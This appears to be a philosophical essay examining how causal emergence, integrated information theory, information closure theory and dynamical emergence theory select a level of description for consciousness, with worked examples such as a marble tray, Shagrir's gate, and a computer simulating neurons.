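Knowing where we put the marble reduces the average uncertainty by 1 bit, to 1/2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits. That reduction equals the grouped description's score. If we instead give the two groups weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the grouped description's score drops to 0.81 bits.

In this chain, the only thing about the marble's present position that affects its next one is whether it is in D. So for descriptions that keep D separate, the score measures only how evenly the test divides its interventions between D and the other hollows.

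| Description | Closed? | How often the test puts the marble in D | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All four separate** | Yes | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| **{A,B},{C},{D}** | Yes | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| **{A,B,C},{D}** | Yes | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| **{A,B},{C,D}** | No | 1/4 | 0.08 bits |
| **All in one group** | Yes | 1/4 | 0 bits |

Hoel reports only the scores of 0.81 and 1. The other scores and the recalculations with changed weights illustrate a general theorem of information theory that grouping states can never raise mutual information if the weights match. A coarse description can therefore score higher than a finer one only if the change of level also changes the weights.

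Effective information is still useful. In the table, it gives very low scores to the grouping that mixes C with D and to the single group, and closure alone doesn't eliminate the single group. But the order of the top three depends on the weights, and no property of the tray determines which weights are right. We couldn't find out by experiment either, because the marble moves with the same probabilities whichever weights we use in the calculation.

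This is awkward for Ma and Kanai, who cite effective information as a way for a system's dynamics to determine the grain. They accept that scientists must first fix the boundary, the division into variables and the space of interventions. Given those choices and a criterion, they say, different observers should converge on the same grain. They also say that experiments can show a choice of interventions to be wrong, just as they can for a choice of units. But experiments can't show this for the weights. Two scientists could agree on every intervention and every result and still rank the levels differently if they chose different weights.

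Eberhardt and Lee had already noticed the problem in *Causal Emergence* (2022). They object that the distribution that gives all states equal weight comes from outside the system, and that interventions on Hoel's groups can be highly ambiguous. In the tray, the ambiguity of "put the marble in {A,B,C}" is harmless, because all three hollows have the same effects. But suppose that a marble in A had a 3 per cent chance of falling into D. The effect of the instruction would then depend on which hollow we chose, and the grouping would no longer be closed. The grouping would still have more effective information than the individual hollows, 0.96 bits to 0.77 (again an illustration), so effective information can favour a level that is not fully closed.

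Their remaining objection is that the result can depend on whether we leave out a variable before or after grouping states. Suppose we group the states into {A,B} and {C,D} and want the probability that a marble in {C,D} will be there two shakes later. The probability is 2/3 if we leave out the middle shake and then group the states, but 5/9 if we group first and then combine two steps. These numbers, too, are only illustrative. Both orders give the same answer when the grouping is closed, so we can meet this objection by accepting a high score only from closed levels.

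Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concludes that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what we can learn from interventions at a given level. If he is right, a grouped level with high effective information resembles one of Dennett's real patterns. It is real and useful to anyone who finds it, but that is not enough to make it the level at which a mind exists.

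Hoel's 2016 paper replies to the suspicion that the experimenter imposes the weights. It suggests that nature may itself intervene on a system with some statistical regularity, so some systems may naturally be fine or coarse, depending on what usually drives them. The level would then depend on the system's surroundings rather than on an observer. If a machine pushed marbles into D half the time and split the rest equally among the other hollows, the fine and grouped descriptions would both score 1 bit. So nature's weights can't make the coarse description score higher than the fine one if they are applied consistently to both levels.

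### Hoel's revision

Hoel has since changed the theory. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he concedes that the original version could detect causal emergence only by assuming equal weights, and that a theory of emergence should not depend on that assumption. He still recommends equal weights at each level because otherwise, he says, we would have to weight a light switch and a bulb by their atoms to assess the causal relation between them.

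The revised measure drops the size term and keeps only effectiveness. For the tray, the fine description scores 0.41, the grouping {A,B},{C},{D} scores 0.58, and {A,B,C},{D} scores 1. Each level then gets credit for what it adds to the levels below it, which gives 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. (Hoel does not work out this example, so these figures are illustrations too.)

The change meets the objection about weights in this case. With the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the fine description scores 0.5, still well below the coarse description's 1. But the coarse description now leads for a different reason. Both descriptions provide one bit about the future, and the fine one scores lower because it needs two bits to name a state. It distinguishes three hollows whose differences don't affect what happens next. That is a fact about the tray, but it looks very much like a fact about how concisely the tray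 can be described.

Hoel would disagree with this reading. In *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), the published version of the theory, he argues that tests such as lumpability and causal closure only identify valid compressions, and that his measure adds what a level contributes causally. He also discards groupings that are inconsistent with the fine dynamics before scoring the rest, which removes many of the ambiguous interventions. *Consilience in Causation* offers further support by showing that over a dozen measures of causation from different fields also find stronger causal relationships at some coarse levels, under many different assumptions. But we should expect these measures to agree because they all combine the same two ingredients, roughly how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific the effects are to their causes, and this makes their agreement less impressive.

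The revised theory doesn't aim at a single level, which is a larger difficulty for Fekete and Edelman. Hoel now thinks that several levels can contribute to how a system works, and he compares any one level to a flat slice through a solid object. Jansma and Hoel extend the method to every possible grouping of states. In a system of five states, with one source, two states in a cycle and two that the system never leaves, only five of the 52 possible groupings add anything. The intuitive grouping into source, cycle and endpoints contributes the most. Jansma and Hoel can also design systems in which only one coarse level contributes. Whether a brain is such a system is an open question, and the theory doesn't imply that it must be.

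Hoel says that someone who wants one level can choose the description with the highest effectiveness and, if several tie, the one with the most states. This is an extra rule, like the exclusion postulate of Tononi's integrated information theory. It may be a good rule, but the causal analysis alone doesn't require it.

### When the finest level always wins

If every fine state leads with certainty to a different next state, no grouping can score higher than the fine states under either version of the theory. The switch is such a system if we take the wheel's positions as the fine states. The wheel scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits of effective information and the contact scores 1 bit. On the revised measure, both have an effectiveness of 1, so the contact contributes nothing.

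We found that the switch's structure lies at the level of the wheel, but we treated the wheel as the bottom level. If we had started with the atoms in the brass, and if their laws were deterministic and never took two different states to the same state, the same reasoning would place the structure at the level of the atoms instead. The argument would also apply to neurons and molecules, so a functionalist would have to look for computational structure in fundamental physics, where brains and silicon chips have little in common.

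Hoel considers this in both versions. He leaves open whether physics has this character and adds that even small sources of genuine chance can grow in chaotic systems. If all uncertainty turned out to be ignorance, he says, it would disappear only from a model of the entire universe, and nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. This is a reasonable defence of causal emergence in ordinary science. In a brain, for example, collisions with surrounding molecules will look like noise unless the description includes those molecules. But then the amount of noise, and therefore the winning level, depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

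Jansma and Hoel state that the calculation assumes a well-defined finest description whose transition probabilities are all known. No one has such a description of a brain. For neuroscience, Hoel makes the more modest proposal of measuring effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons to see where it peaks. This could show whether groups have higher effective information than single neurons under a given choice of weights, but comparing either with ion channels would require the same measurements on ion channels.

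### Grouping the values of a signal

So far we have grouped states of a whole system, but we can also group the values that one part can take. In a well-known example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can lie in a low, middle or high band of voltages. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

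If we group low and middle voltages as 0 and call high 1, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the gate computes AND. If we instead call low 0 and group middle and high as 1, the output is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the gate computes OR. This is more than a swap of the labels 0 and 1, because the middle voltage moves from the group with low to the group with high.

All three descriptions of the gate are closed, since in each of them the grouped inputs determine the grouped output. Effective information does not separate AND from OR either. Two binary inputs have four equally likely combinations, and under AND one of them gives 1 and three give 0. The uncertainty about the output is

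*1/4 × log₂ 4 + 3/4 × log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits*,

and the inputs remove all of it. Under OR the proportions are reversed and the score is the same. With three bands there are nine combinations, of which one gives high, one gives low and seven give middle, so the score is 0.99 bits. These scores do not come from Shagrir and serve only as an illustration.

The three-valued description therefore scores highest, but Hoel's revision of the theory reverses the ranking. The revision divides each score by the most information the output could carry, which is 1 bit for two values and 1.58 bits for three. AND and OR then tie at 0.81, and the three-valued description falls to 0.62. Neither version of the theory gives a reason to prefer AND to OR.

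Ma and Kanai suggest a better criterion, taken from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Unlike the choice of names for the digits, the sorting of voltages into digits is not arbitrary if the mechanism itself processes some voltages alike and others differently. Shagrir's gate treats all three bands differently, which is a sound reason to favour the three-valued description if we consider the gate alone. In a circuit, however, the next component might respond only to high voltages. It would then treat low and middle alike, and AND would be the natural description of the gate. If the next component instead treated middle and high alike, the natural description would be OR.

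In both circuits, the next component determines what the gate computes, so no observer has to choose. But the gate itself is the same in both, so its computation is not intrinsic in the strict sense, which requires that any perfect duplicate of the gate perform the same computation. A functionalist could accept this for a single gate inside a brain, because the gate's neighbours are also part of the brain. It is harder to accept for the brain's own outputs, because a muscle or a machine at the other end of a nerve could then help determine what the person feels.

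### Grouping time steps

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* describes the usual kind of coarse-graining as an average over small elements and short time steps. One can also keep the states as they are and observe the system less often.

Suppose a system cycles through three states, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. If we read it at every third step, it seems to stand still, like a brain rhythm sampled once per cycle. Each state then leads to itself, so the system has three fixed points. If we read it at every second step, it runs through the cycle backwards.

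These are very different structures. Someone who thinks that experience depends on structure might expect the cycle to go with a changing experience and the fixed points with a constant one. Yet effective information is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in all three cases, because each state still leads with certainty to a next state of its own. The revised score is 1 in all three. Closure makes no difference either, since a Markov chain that we read less often is still a Markov chain. (The example and its numbers are illustrations.)

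Averaging over three steps does change the score. The mean of 0, 1 and 2 is 1 wherever in the cycle we begin, so the averaged description has only one state and scores zero. This is a good reason not to average over a whole cycle, but it doesn't establish which of the descriptions without averaging is right.

Dividing the score by the time a step takes would always favour the shortest step, in any system, because reading a chain less often while keeping the same states can never increase its effective information. The cycle would get 1.58 bits per original step if we read it at every step, but only 0.53 if we read it at every third. A digital device with a clock has a shortest step, but a neuron's voltage changes continuously, so its score per second would grow without limit as we took readings closer together.

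The choice of time step can also reverse the result of a test on the states. Grouping neighbouring positions of the switch's wheel failed when we read the switch after every pull. When we read it after every second pull, the first position leads to the third, the second to the fourth, the third to the first and the fourth to the second. Each pair now leads as a whole to the other pair, so the grouping is closed. It has the same formal structure as the contact does after single pulls, two states that alternate, although each pair combines a position in which the lamp is on with one in which it is off. We therefore have to choose a time step before testing which states belong together.

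## Theories that let the system's own dynamics select one level

We can calculate closure and effective information for a tray of marbles as easily as for a brain, and neither measure gives us a reason to think that the level it picks out is the one that matters for experience. Some theories of consciousness are meant to supply that reason. They work from claims about what experience is like towards a quantity, or a kind of pattern, that determines a level without an observer having to choose it.

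### Integrated information and exclusion

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has the most explicit rule for selecting a level. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from properties they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They then look for a physical counterpart of each property. On their view, something exists physically if it can affect other things and be affected by them, which they call *cause-effect power*. The physical basis of an experience must have this power over itself and have it as a whole.

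Definiteness bears on the choice of level. Someone who wakes up in a white room sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left half, but she doesn't see the wall behind her head. In an earlier version of the theory, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, claim that each experience has unique borders and a particular grain in space and time. The physical counterpart of this claim is the *exclusion postulate*, which says that among overlapping systems, only the one with the most integrated information has an experience. The comparison includes smaller and larger systems, each at every grain.

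*Integrated information*, written φₛ, measures how much a system in its present state constrains its own past and future as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. (The φ in the test for systemic properties could stand for any property, but φₛ is one particular quantity.) To calculate it, we look for the division of the system that makes the least difference, replace the signals between the parts with random noise, and see how much the probabilities change. If *p* is the probability of the next state that the intact system most strongly favours, and *q* is the probability of that state after the cut, the score for effects is

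*p × log₂(p / q)*.

The score for causes comes from a similar comparison with the state the system was probably in before. The overall score is the lower of the two, on the principle that the weaker one limits the whole.

### A pair that scores higher as one unit

Hoel and colleagues showed in 2016 that an earlier version of this measure could peak at a coarse grain. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for the current version. Its smallest example has two units, A and B. Each unit is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on the current values of both.

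| Unit now | Neighbour now | Probability that the unit is 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Suppose both units are now 0. With B held at 0, A alone scores zero because its current value doesn't affect its next value. The same is true of B. Together they score 0.005. If we cut the link from B to A and feed A a random signal instead, the probability that A stays at 0 falls only from 0.95 to 0.945, so the pair barely acts as a whole.

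Now treat the pair as a single unit, α, which is 1 if A and B are both 1 and is otherwise 0.

1. If α is 1, it stays at 1 with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it changes to 0 with a probability of 0.0975.
2. If α is 0, the pair could be in any of three states. If we give them equal weight, the probability that both units become 1 is about 0.003, so α stays at 0 with a probability of 0.997.
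3. If we cut α's influence on itself, its two starting states are equally likely, and the probability that it is 0 next is (0.997 + 0.0975) / 2 ≈ 0.547.
4. The score for effects is 0.997 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547) ≈ 0.86.
5. Given that α is 0 now, the probability that it was 0 before is 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.0975) ≈ 0.911. The score for causes is 0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547) ≈ 0.79.

The lower score counts, and Marshall and colleagues give it as 0.788. This is about 150 times the score of the separate units, so α is selected. Marshall and colleagues report the probabilities and the final scores, but the steps in between are a reconstruction.

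Effective information favoured coarse levels only because a change of level also changed the weights. The weights change here too, since the calculation puts α into 0 and 1 equally often although three of the pair's four states count as 0. But this doesn't explain α's higher score, because α still scores about 0.36, far more than 0.005, if we give its two states weights of 3/4 and 1/4. If the scores were closer, the weights could determine which level scored higher. Albantakis and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that observed frequencies belong to an outside observer's point of view, not the system's. This is a good reason to ignore observed frequencies, but we still have to choose the level at which to make the weights equal, because weights that are equal for α are unequal for the pair.

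Which level scores highest also depends on the present state. If A and B are both 1, they stay that way with probability 0.9025. If we replace the signals between them with noise, each has an even chance of being 1 next, so the probability that both are 1 falls to 0.25. The pair then scores 0.9025 × log₂(0.9025 / 0.25) ≈ 1.67. The single unit α scores about 0.90, and no single unit with two states can score more than 1. (The figures for changed weights and for this state are illustrations and don't come from the paper.) The same network would therefore have its experience at the fine grain when both units are 1 and at the coarse grain when both are 0. The theory permits this, because it defines a conscious system as a set of units in a particular state. But the level of a brain's experience might then change from one moment to the next.

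### Which groups may count as units

Marshall and colleagues allow a group to be treated as one unit only if it has more integrated information than any smaller system inside it. Raising the score is not enough. The version of the theory in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* lacked this condition. To show why it is needed, they describe two unconnected units. Each scores 0.024 alone and the two together score zero, so treating them as one unit would create integration where there is none. A faint connection raises the joint score to 0.005, which is still too low, but with a strong connection the pair qualifies.

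A network of four units in a square illustrates the condition. Each unit depends mostly on whether both units in the opposite row are 1. When all four are 0, each row scores 0.044 and the whole square scores 0.020, so a row may count as one unit but the square may not. If each row is treated as a unit that is 1 only when both its members are 1, the system of two rows scores 1.004. Units can also extend over time. In a network of eight units, the highest-scoring system at the finest grain scores 0.135. Grouping the network into two units of four members each, whose states depend on what one member does over two steps, gives a system that scores 1.118.

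Every unit must have exactly two states, however coarse it is. Marshall and colleagues argue that a third state would require a mechanism inside the unit to tell the states apart, and that this mechanism belongs to a finer grain. The requirement implies that a group of neurons could fire faster, and so affect the rest of the brain, without changing what the person experiences, as long as the faster firing didn't switch the group to its other state.

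We do not yet know which units a human brain has according to the theory. As an example, Marshall and colleagues assume that they are minicolumns, narrow columns of cortex that each contain roughly a hundred neurons. The state of each unit might then cover about 30 milliseconds, which fits estimates of how far apart in time two stimuli must be for people not to perceive them as simultaneous. If this is right, an experience changes only when a minicolumn switches between its two states, and single impulses and slow chemical changes matter only if they cause such a switch.

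### Why only the maximum?

The claim that every experience is definite doesn't imply that only the system with the highest score has one. Neurons and minicolumns could each have a definite experience. Marshall and colleagues fill this gap with a *principle of maximal existence*, according to which the candidate that exists the most, among those competing, is the one that actually exists. A critic can fairly object that this is a stipulation, since the tallest building in a city doesn't prevent the others from existing. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* (2023) describes even the theory's account of the essential properties of experience as only "purportedly self-evident", and the principle is not one of those properties.

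Defenders can reply that buildings don't share bricks, whereas overlapping systems share units, and that we shouldn't count the cause-effect power of the same unit several times. This reply works only if causal power assigned to one level must be subtracted from the others. If descriptions of neurons and of molecules describe the same causes twice, nothing has to be subtracted. A better reply is that exclusion would explain a good deal. Marshall and colleagues say that it can explain why individual brains are conscious but nations are not, and why we see movement in a film shown at 30 frames per second but are not aware of single neurons firing. However, these explanations depend on integrated information peaking in the right places, and nobody has calculated it for a brain, let alone a nation.

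The principle also has a serious drawback. According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* (2025), the theory implies that systems without maximal integrated information exist, at best, only from the perspective of another conscious entity. If integrated information is maximal at the level of minicolumns, single neurons don't truly exist. The theory keeps minds from depending on observers, as Fekete and Edelman wanted, but it makes nearly everything else observer-dependent.

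Exclusion also makes consciousness an extrinsic property, because whether a brain has the highest score depends partly on the scores of larger systems that contain it. If a perfect duplicate of a conscious brain were wired into a network with a higher score, the duplicate would have no experience of its own. This is an odd result for a theory that treats experience as existing for itself, although it is compatible with the requirement that no observer should settle what a system experiences.

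Ties are a further difficulty, because a conscious system must score strictly higher than every system it overlaps. If two overlapping systems share the highest score, neither qualifies. The network of eight has such a tie at its finest grain, where units A, C, E and G score 0.135 and so do overlapping symmetrical sets such as B, C, F and G. The tie doesn't matter here because a coarser system scores higher.

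Exact ties are unlikely in a noisy brain, but near ties are also a problem. Suppose a brain's neurons score 100 and its minicolumns 101. A tiny change in one synapse could reverse the order and give the person an experience with a different structure, while her behaviour hardly changed. Chalmers thought it very implausible that someone's experience could switch between red and blue without her noticing, and this switch would be just as hard to notice. A defender would have to show that the two structures feel nearly the same, since structures at different grains can be very different.

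### The size of the search

Even if the rule is right, no one can apply it to a brain. Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, say that calculating integrated information is usually infeasible for networks much larger than about ten nodes. Much of the calculation is a search for the division of the network that makes the least difference, and the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the network's size. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, approximate this search by using the correlations between recordings to guess the division.

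The shortcut doesn't help with the search over grains. If a candidate unit has *n* members and covers *t* time steps, the number of ways to sort its histories into two states is

*2^(2^(tn)) − 2*.

Two members and one step allow 14 mappings, half of which are the other half with the names 0 and 1 swapped. Two members and two steps allow 65,534, and four members and two steps, as in the network of eight, allow about 10⁷⁷. The scores of 1.004 and 1.118 come from particular mappings that looked promising, so they show that some coarse system scores higher than the finest grain, but not which coarse system scores highest.

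There could be a fact about which level the system's dynamics select even if nobody could ever compute it. By the theory's own account, the calculation requires complete knowledge of how the finest units behave, and its principles are a guide to likely candidates. A neuroscientist deciding whether to study neurons or minicolumns must still rely on other evidence.

### Closure with information about the world

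Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, emphasize prediction more than a system's power over itself. They observe that we are not aware of the noisy activity of our individual neurons or of the large-scale interactions between people. They propose that a process is conscious if its present state predicts its next state as well as the state of the entire universe could, and it also carries information about its environment.

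They call the combination of self-prediction and information about the environment *non-trivial informational closure*, or NTIC. If *Y* is the process and *E* its environment, then

*NTIC = I(Y next; E now) − I(Y next; E now | Y now)*,

where *I* is mutual information. The first term is the information that the environment gives about the next state of the process. The second is the information that it still gives to someone who already knows the present state of the process. The theory equates the content of an experience with the present state of the process, and the level of consciousness with its NTIC.

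A simple illustration uses processes and environments with two equally likely states.

| Process and environment | First term | Second term | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both alternate, in step with each other** | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| **The process copies a series of coin tosses** | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| **The process alternates, with no relation to its environment** | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

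The copier fails because its present state carries no information about the next toss. The isolated process can be predicted perfectly from its own present state, but it carries no information about anything else, so its closure is trivial.

The tray of marbles helps explain why this theory favours coarse levels. We treated the shakes as random, but the universe includes the hand that shakes the tray, and the hand's exact movement might determine which shallow hollow the marble reaches. If so, the description with four hollows isn't closed, because knowing the movement would improve the prediction. The grouping {A,B,C},{D} is still closed, since no shake moves the marble between the two groups. Chang and colleagues think something similar happens in the brain. The intervals between a neuron's impulses are irregular, but its average firing rate and the pattern of activity across many neurons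 are more stable. The researchers therefore expect conscious processes at the level of populations of neurons.

They also argue that NTIC can peak at an intermediate scale, because it is zero at both extremes. If the process were the entire universe, it would have no environment to carry information about, and if the environment were the entire universe, there would be no process. But this argument is about how much of the world belongs to the system, so it doesn't show that a coarse description of a brain has more NTIC than a fine description of the same brain. Their limit on how much information a system and its environment can share is reached when the description keeps every detail of the system. The closure requirement therefore has to rule out the fine levels, and more than one coarse level may meet it.

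The main objection to the theory is that it concerns prediction rather than causation. For example, a row of lights could copy a regular signal one step later. The lights carry information about the signal, and because the signal is regular, we can predict their next state from their present one. They therefore have positive NTIC, so the theory implies that they are conscious. But switching one of the lights by hand would not affect what the lights do next, because the signal alone determines that.

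Chang and colleagues acknowledge such cases, which they call *passive adaptation*. They reply that a real system's senses give it only a partial and noisy view of its environment, so it will usually achieve more NTIC by modelling the environment than by copying it. This plausibly explains why brains would score higher than rows of lights, but not why the lights should have any experience at all. The theory would be more convincing with a condition that excluded them.

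### Experience as a path through clusters

Fekete and Edelman developed their own answer to the question they raised in 2011, building on earlier work by Fekete. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019) explain and revise this theory in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*. The original theory concerns the paths in a system's trajectory space. If every path is possible, the paths fill the space evenly and the system makes no distinctions among them. If some paths are impossible, the space has gaps, and the remaining paths can form clusters. The system then distinguishes between regions of the space without an observer having to divide it up. *Representational capacity* measures the complexity of this structure, including its holes.

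Mathematicians can use *persistent homology* to find clusters without choosing a scale in advance. The method identifies structure that stays the same over a wide range of scales. Suppose we measure a voltage and a concentration in a cell and observe four states: (0, 0), (0, 3), (10, 0) and (10, 3). We join any two states within a distance *r* of each other. When *r* is below 3, the four states are separate. From 3 up to 10, there are two clusters, one for each voltage. At 10 and above, all four states are joined. The two clusters last over the widest range of distances before everything merges, so they are a good candidate for the structure of the data.

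But this result depends on how we measure distance. If we express the concentration in a unit ten times smaller, the states become (0, 0), (0, 30), (10, 0) and (10, 30). States with the same concentration now join first, so the two clusters correspond to concentrations instead of voltages, even though nothing in the cell has changed. A theory that derives experience from clusters therefore needs the system itself to determine the right measure of distance.

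Dynamical emergence theory partly addresses the problem of choosing a level, because it groups states by how they change and not only by how close they are. Moyal and colleagues identify experience with a system's path through a set of coarse states. The dynamics must preserve the division into coarse states over time, so that the boundaries between them remain stable. They mention *Markov partitions*, in which the present coarse state determines which can come next, and *generating partitions*, in which a long enough sequence of coarse states identifies the exact underlying state.

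They give two reasons to expect such coarse states in people. We can't tell two stimuli apart when the difference between them is too small, which suggests that the states of experience are discrete rather than continuous. Activity in the waking brain also tends to settle into a coordinated pattern across many neurons for a while and then shift abruptly to another. The theory therefore points to large populations of neurons, as the theory of Chang and colleagues does, but it picks them out differently.

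Moyal and colleagues also separate a system's capacity for experience from the amount of experience it is having. Someone looking at a blank wall may be as alert as someone watching a busy street, so the set of paths open to her brain may be just as complex. But the path her brain is actually following is probably simpler. They propose to measure the amount of experience by the complexity of that path, and cite evidence that more complex images often produce more complex electrical activity in the brain.

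The hardest problem for the theory is that several divisions of the same system could be stable. Moyal and colleagues respond by giving up the search for one objectively right grain for the dynamics. They think that neural activity and experience both have structure at several scales. This reasonably describes seeing a face, which has a shape, features and fine texture. But it solves the original problem only if the scales belong to one structure. If each scale has a complete structure of its own, Fekete and Edelman's demand for uniqueness applies again, and we need to explain why the person doesn't have several experiences at once.

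### What recordings have found

Researchers have looked for a preferred grain in real brains, mostly by varying the time step. In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) first tested an earlier measure of integrated information, Φ, on a simulated system of two parts that affected each other after ten time steps. Φ was highest at ten steps, as it should have been. It still peaked there when they made the delays irregular, and when they added a third part and measured only two.

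They then analysed electrical recordings from 15 sites across the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. Because the calculation takes so much computation, they treated each pair of sites as a separate system and reduced each signal to two states, above or below its median. They progressively lengthened the time step in two ways, either by comparing states further apart in time or by averaging the signal over longer windows.

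Φ had no intermediate peak with either method. It tended to fall as the intervals grew longer, but it rose as the averaging windows grew longer. The ratio of waking Φ to Φ under anaesthesia peaked at about 5 milliseconds when Leung and Tsuchiya used intervals, but with averaging it was highest at the shortest time step. The peak at 5 milliseconds might reveal a time scale that matters for being awake, but it doesn't support the exclusion postulate, which requires a maximum of integrated information itself. The study doesn't refute the postulate either, because two sites in a fly's brain are a very small part of whatever system might be conscious.

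In *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026) found higher closure under propofol and xenon than in waking people, which seems to count against any theory that links consciousness with closure. They studied 14 adults, of whom four received propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. They used 61 electrodes to estimate the activity of 46 brain regions and searched for summaries of two to nine variables that were as closed as possible, meaning that the detailed activity of the regions added as little as possible to a prediction based on the summary's own past. The result held for summaries of all eight sizes.

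Milinkovic and colleagues also repeated each search 100 times from random starting points. The waking brain was better organised in that many of its searches arrived at almost the same summary. Under propofol and xenon, the searches were more likely to end at different summaries, each nearly as closed as the others. Under ketamine, which left people with dreamlike experiences, the agreement between searches did not change significantly. The groups were small, however, and these differences between the drugs were not statistically reliable.

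These results show that closure alone is a poor guide to whether someone is conscious. A summary can be closed and still behave almost like random noise. The results don't refute the theory of Chang and colleagues, because their measure also requires information about the environment, which the study didn't measure. If waking experience requires one dominant pattern of activity, a theory also needs to explain why several equally good patterns can't each support an experience.

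### Where the theories disagree

The pull-cord switch is simple enough to compare what each theory implies. Suppose a motor tugs the cord once a second, so that the next position of the wheel depends only on the present one, and let the lamp be the environment. No one thinks that a switch has experiences, but the theories select different structures in it. (These applications are illustrations.)

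Under information closure theory, both structures in the switch are conscious processes. The wheel's four positions predict one another perfectly, and so do the contact's two states. The lamp gives one bit of information about each structure, and nothing more once we know that structure's present state. Both therefore have an NTIC of 1 bit, so they have the same level of consciousness but different contents.

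If we treat the wheel as a single unit, integrated information theory selects the description based on the contact. A unit can have only two states, so we have to group the wheel's positions into two sets. Grouping them by the contact gives a unit that always changes to its other state and scores 1. Grouping neighbouring positions gives a unit whose present state doesn't help predict its next one, and it scores zero. But we could also build the four-step cycle from two separate cells, where the left cell copies the right and the right takes the opposite of the left. Together these cells score 2, so the theory selects the structure with four states. The two devices go through the same cycle, but the theory gives them different structures because they have different parts.

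Dynamical emergence theory probably selects the description in terms of the wheel over the one in terms of the contact. Moyal and colleagues require the coarse description to be topologically equivalent to the fine one, and the contact's record of "on, off, on, off" is the same whether the wheel started in its first or its third position. If they accepted any division with stable boundaries, the contact would also qualify.

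They would also give different results for a dreaming brain that has almost no contact with the outside world. Integrated information theory treats the outside world as background, so the loss of contact need not reduce the experience. In dynamical emergence theory, only the path of the brain's own activity matters. In information closure theory, the result depends on what counts as the environment. If the environment is the outside world, a vivid dream should involve very little consciousness, because the brain's activity carries hardly any information about the sleeper's surroundings. Chang and colleagues allow the environment to include other processes in the brain, which would let the dream count as a rich experience. But then we have to decide which parts of the brain belong to the conscious process and which to its environment before we can say how conscious the dreamer is.

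## Applying the tests to a digital computer that simulates neurons

Engineers can list every part of a computer and say exactly which state follows which, which nobody can do for a brain. In *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, Fekete and Edelman apply their requirement to a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons. They conclude that the formal correspondence between the computer and the network is at best partial, and that the computer cannot realise some essential properties of real neurons or some fundamental properties of experience. One of their objections concerns how a computer stores numbers.

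### One pattern, four numbers

A computer might store the voltage of a simulated neuron as a pattern of eight bits. Fekete and Edelman point out that the pattern 11111111 can stand for −0, −1, −127 or 255, depending on the number format. The pattern alone doesn't determine the format, so it seems someone outside the machine must decide what voltage the neuron has.

| Format | Value of 11111111 | Pattern after adding 1 |
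|---|---|---|
| **Unsigned** | 255 | 00000000 |
| **Two's complement** | −1 | 00000000 |
| **Ones' complement** | −0 | 00000001 |
| **Sign and magnitude** | −127 | 11111110 |

But the machine's behaviour rules out some of these readings. As the last column shows, the first two formats can share an adding circuit, while each of the others needs a different one. (In the unsigned format, 256 doesn't fit into eight bits, so the count starts again at 0.) The difference between 255 and −1 also matters when the program compares numbers. If a neuron fires whenever its value exceeds 100, 11111111 makes it fire under an unsigned comparison but not under a signed one, and the program contains one comparison or the other.

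The only remaining choice is what to call the stored values. A programmer can describe the same value as −40 millivolts or as 30 millivolts above the resting voltage without changing what the computer does next.

This answers the objection about number formats, but it doesn't show that the computer has the structure of the neural network. Renaming preserves structure because it pairs the old states with the new ones one-to-one. The computer's states can't be paired with the network's this way, because the computer has many more. Suppose a computer has 20 bits, including those that record which instruction comes next, and simulates two cells that each hold 0 or 1. The computer has about a million states and the network has four. To get from the computer's states to the network's, we have to ignore some of the bits and group together states that differ only in those bits.

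The neural-level structure is therefore a coarse-graining, and we can test it by intervention. If we change the bits that represent one neuron in a working program, the bits that represent its neighbours change at the next step as the model predicts. The structure of the machine's instructions also passes this test, and neither structure depends on how anyone interprets the bits.

### A match that comes and goes

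Fekete and Edelman also object that the computer matches the network only some of the time. In many models, all the neurons change together at each step, but an ordinary processor updates them one after another. If three neurons are all about to change from 0 to 1, the eight combinations of old and new values form the corners of a cube, and each single update moves along one edge. The network goes straight from 000 to 111, while the computer first passes through two other corners, such as 100 and 110. The updates can happen in six different orders, which together pass through all eight corners.

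If all thousand neurons change in a step, a computer that updates them one at a time passes through 999 intermediate states. The simulated network is in none of those states during that step, so the computer's state matches the network's only when the update is complete.

We could respond by reading the machine's state only at completed steps, but something in the machine must determine when those moments occur. If an observer has to choose them, the structure depends on the observer again.

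Suppose that, of the two swapping cells from the earlier examples, the left holds 0 and the right holds 1. If a program copies the right value into the left cell, both cells hold 1. If it then copies the left value into the right cell, both still hold 1, and the swap has failed. A correct program first works out both new values in spare memory, then copies them into the main memory one at a time. During the copying, the main memory goes from 01 to 11 to 10.

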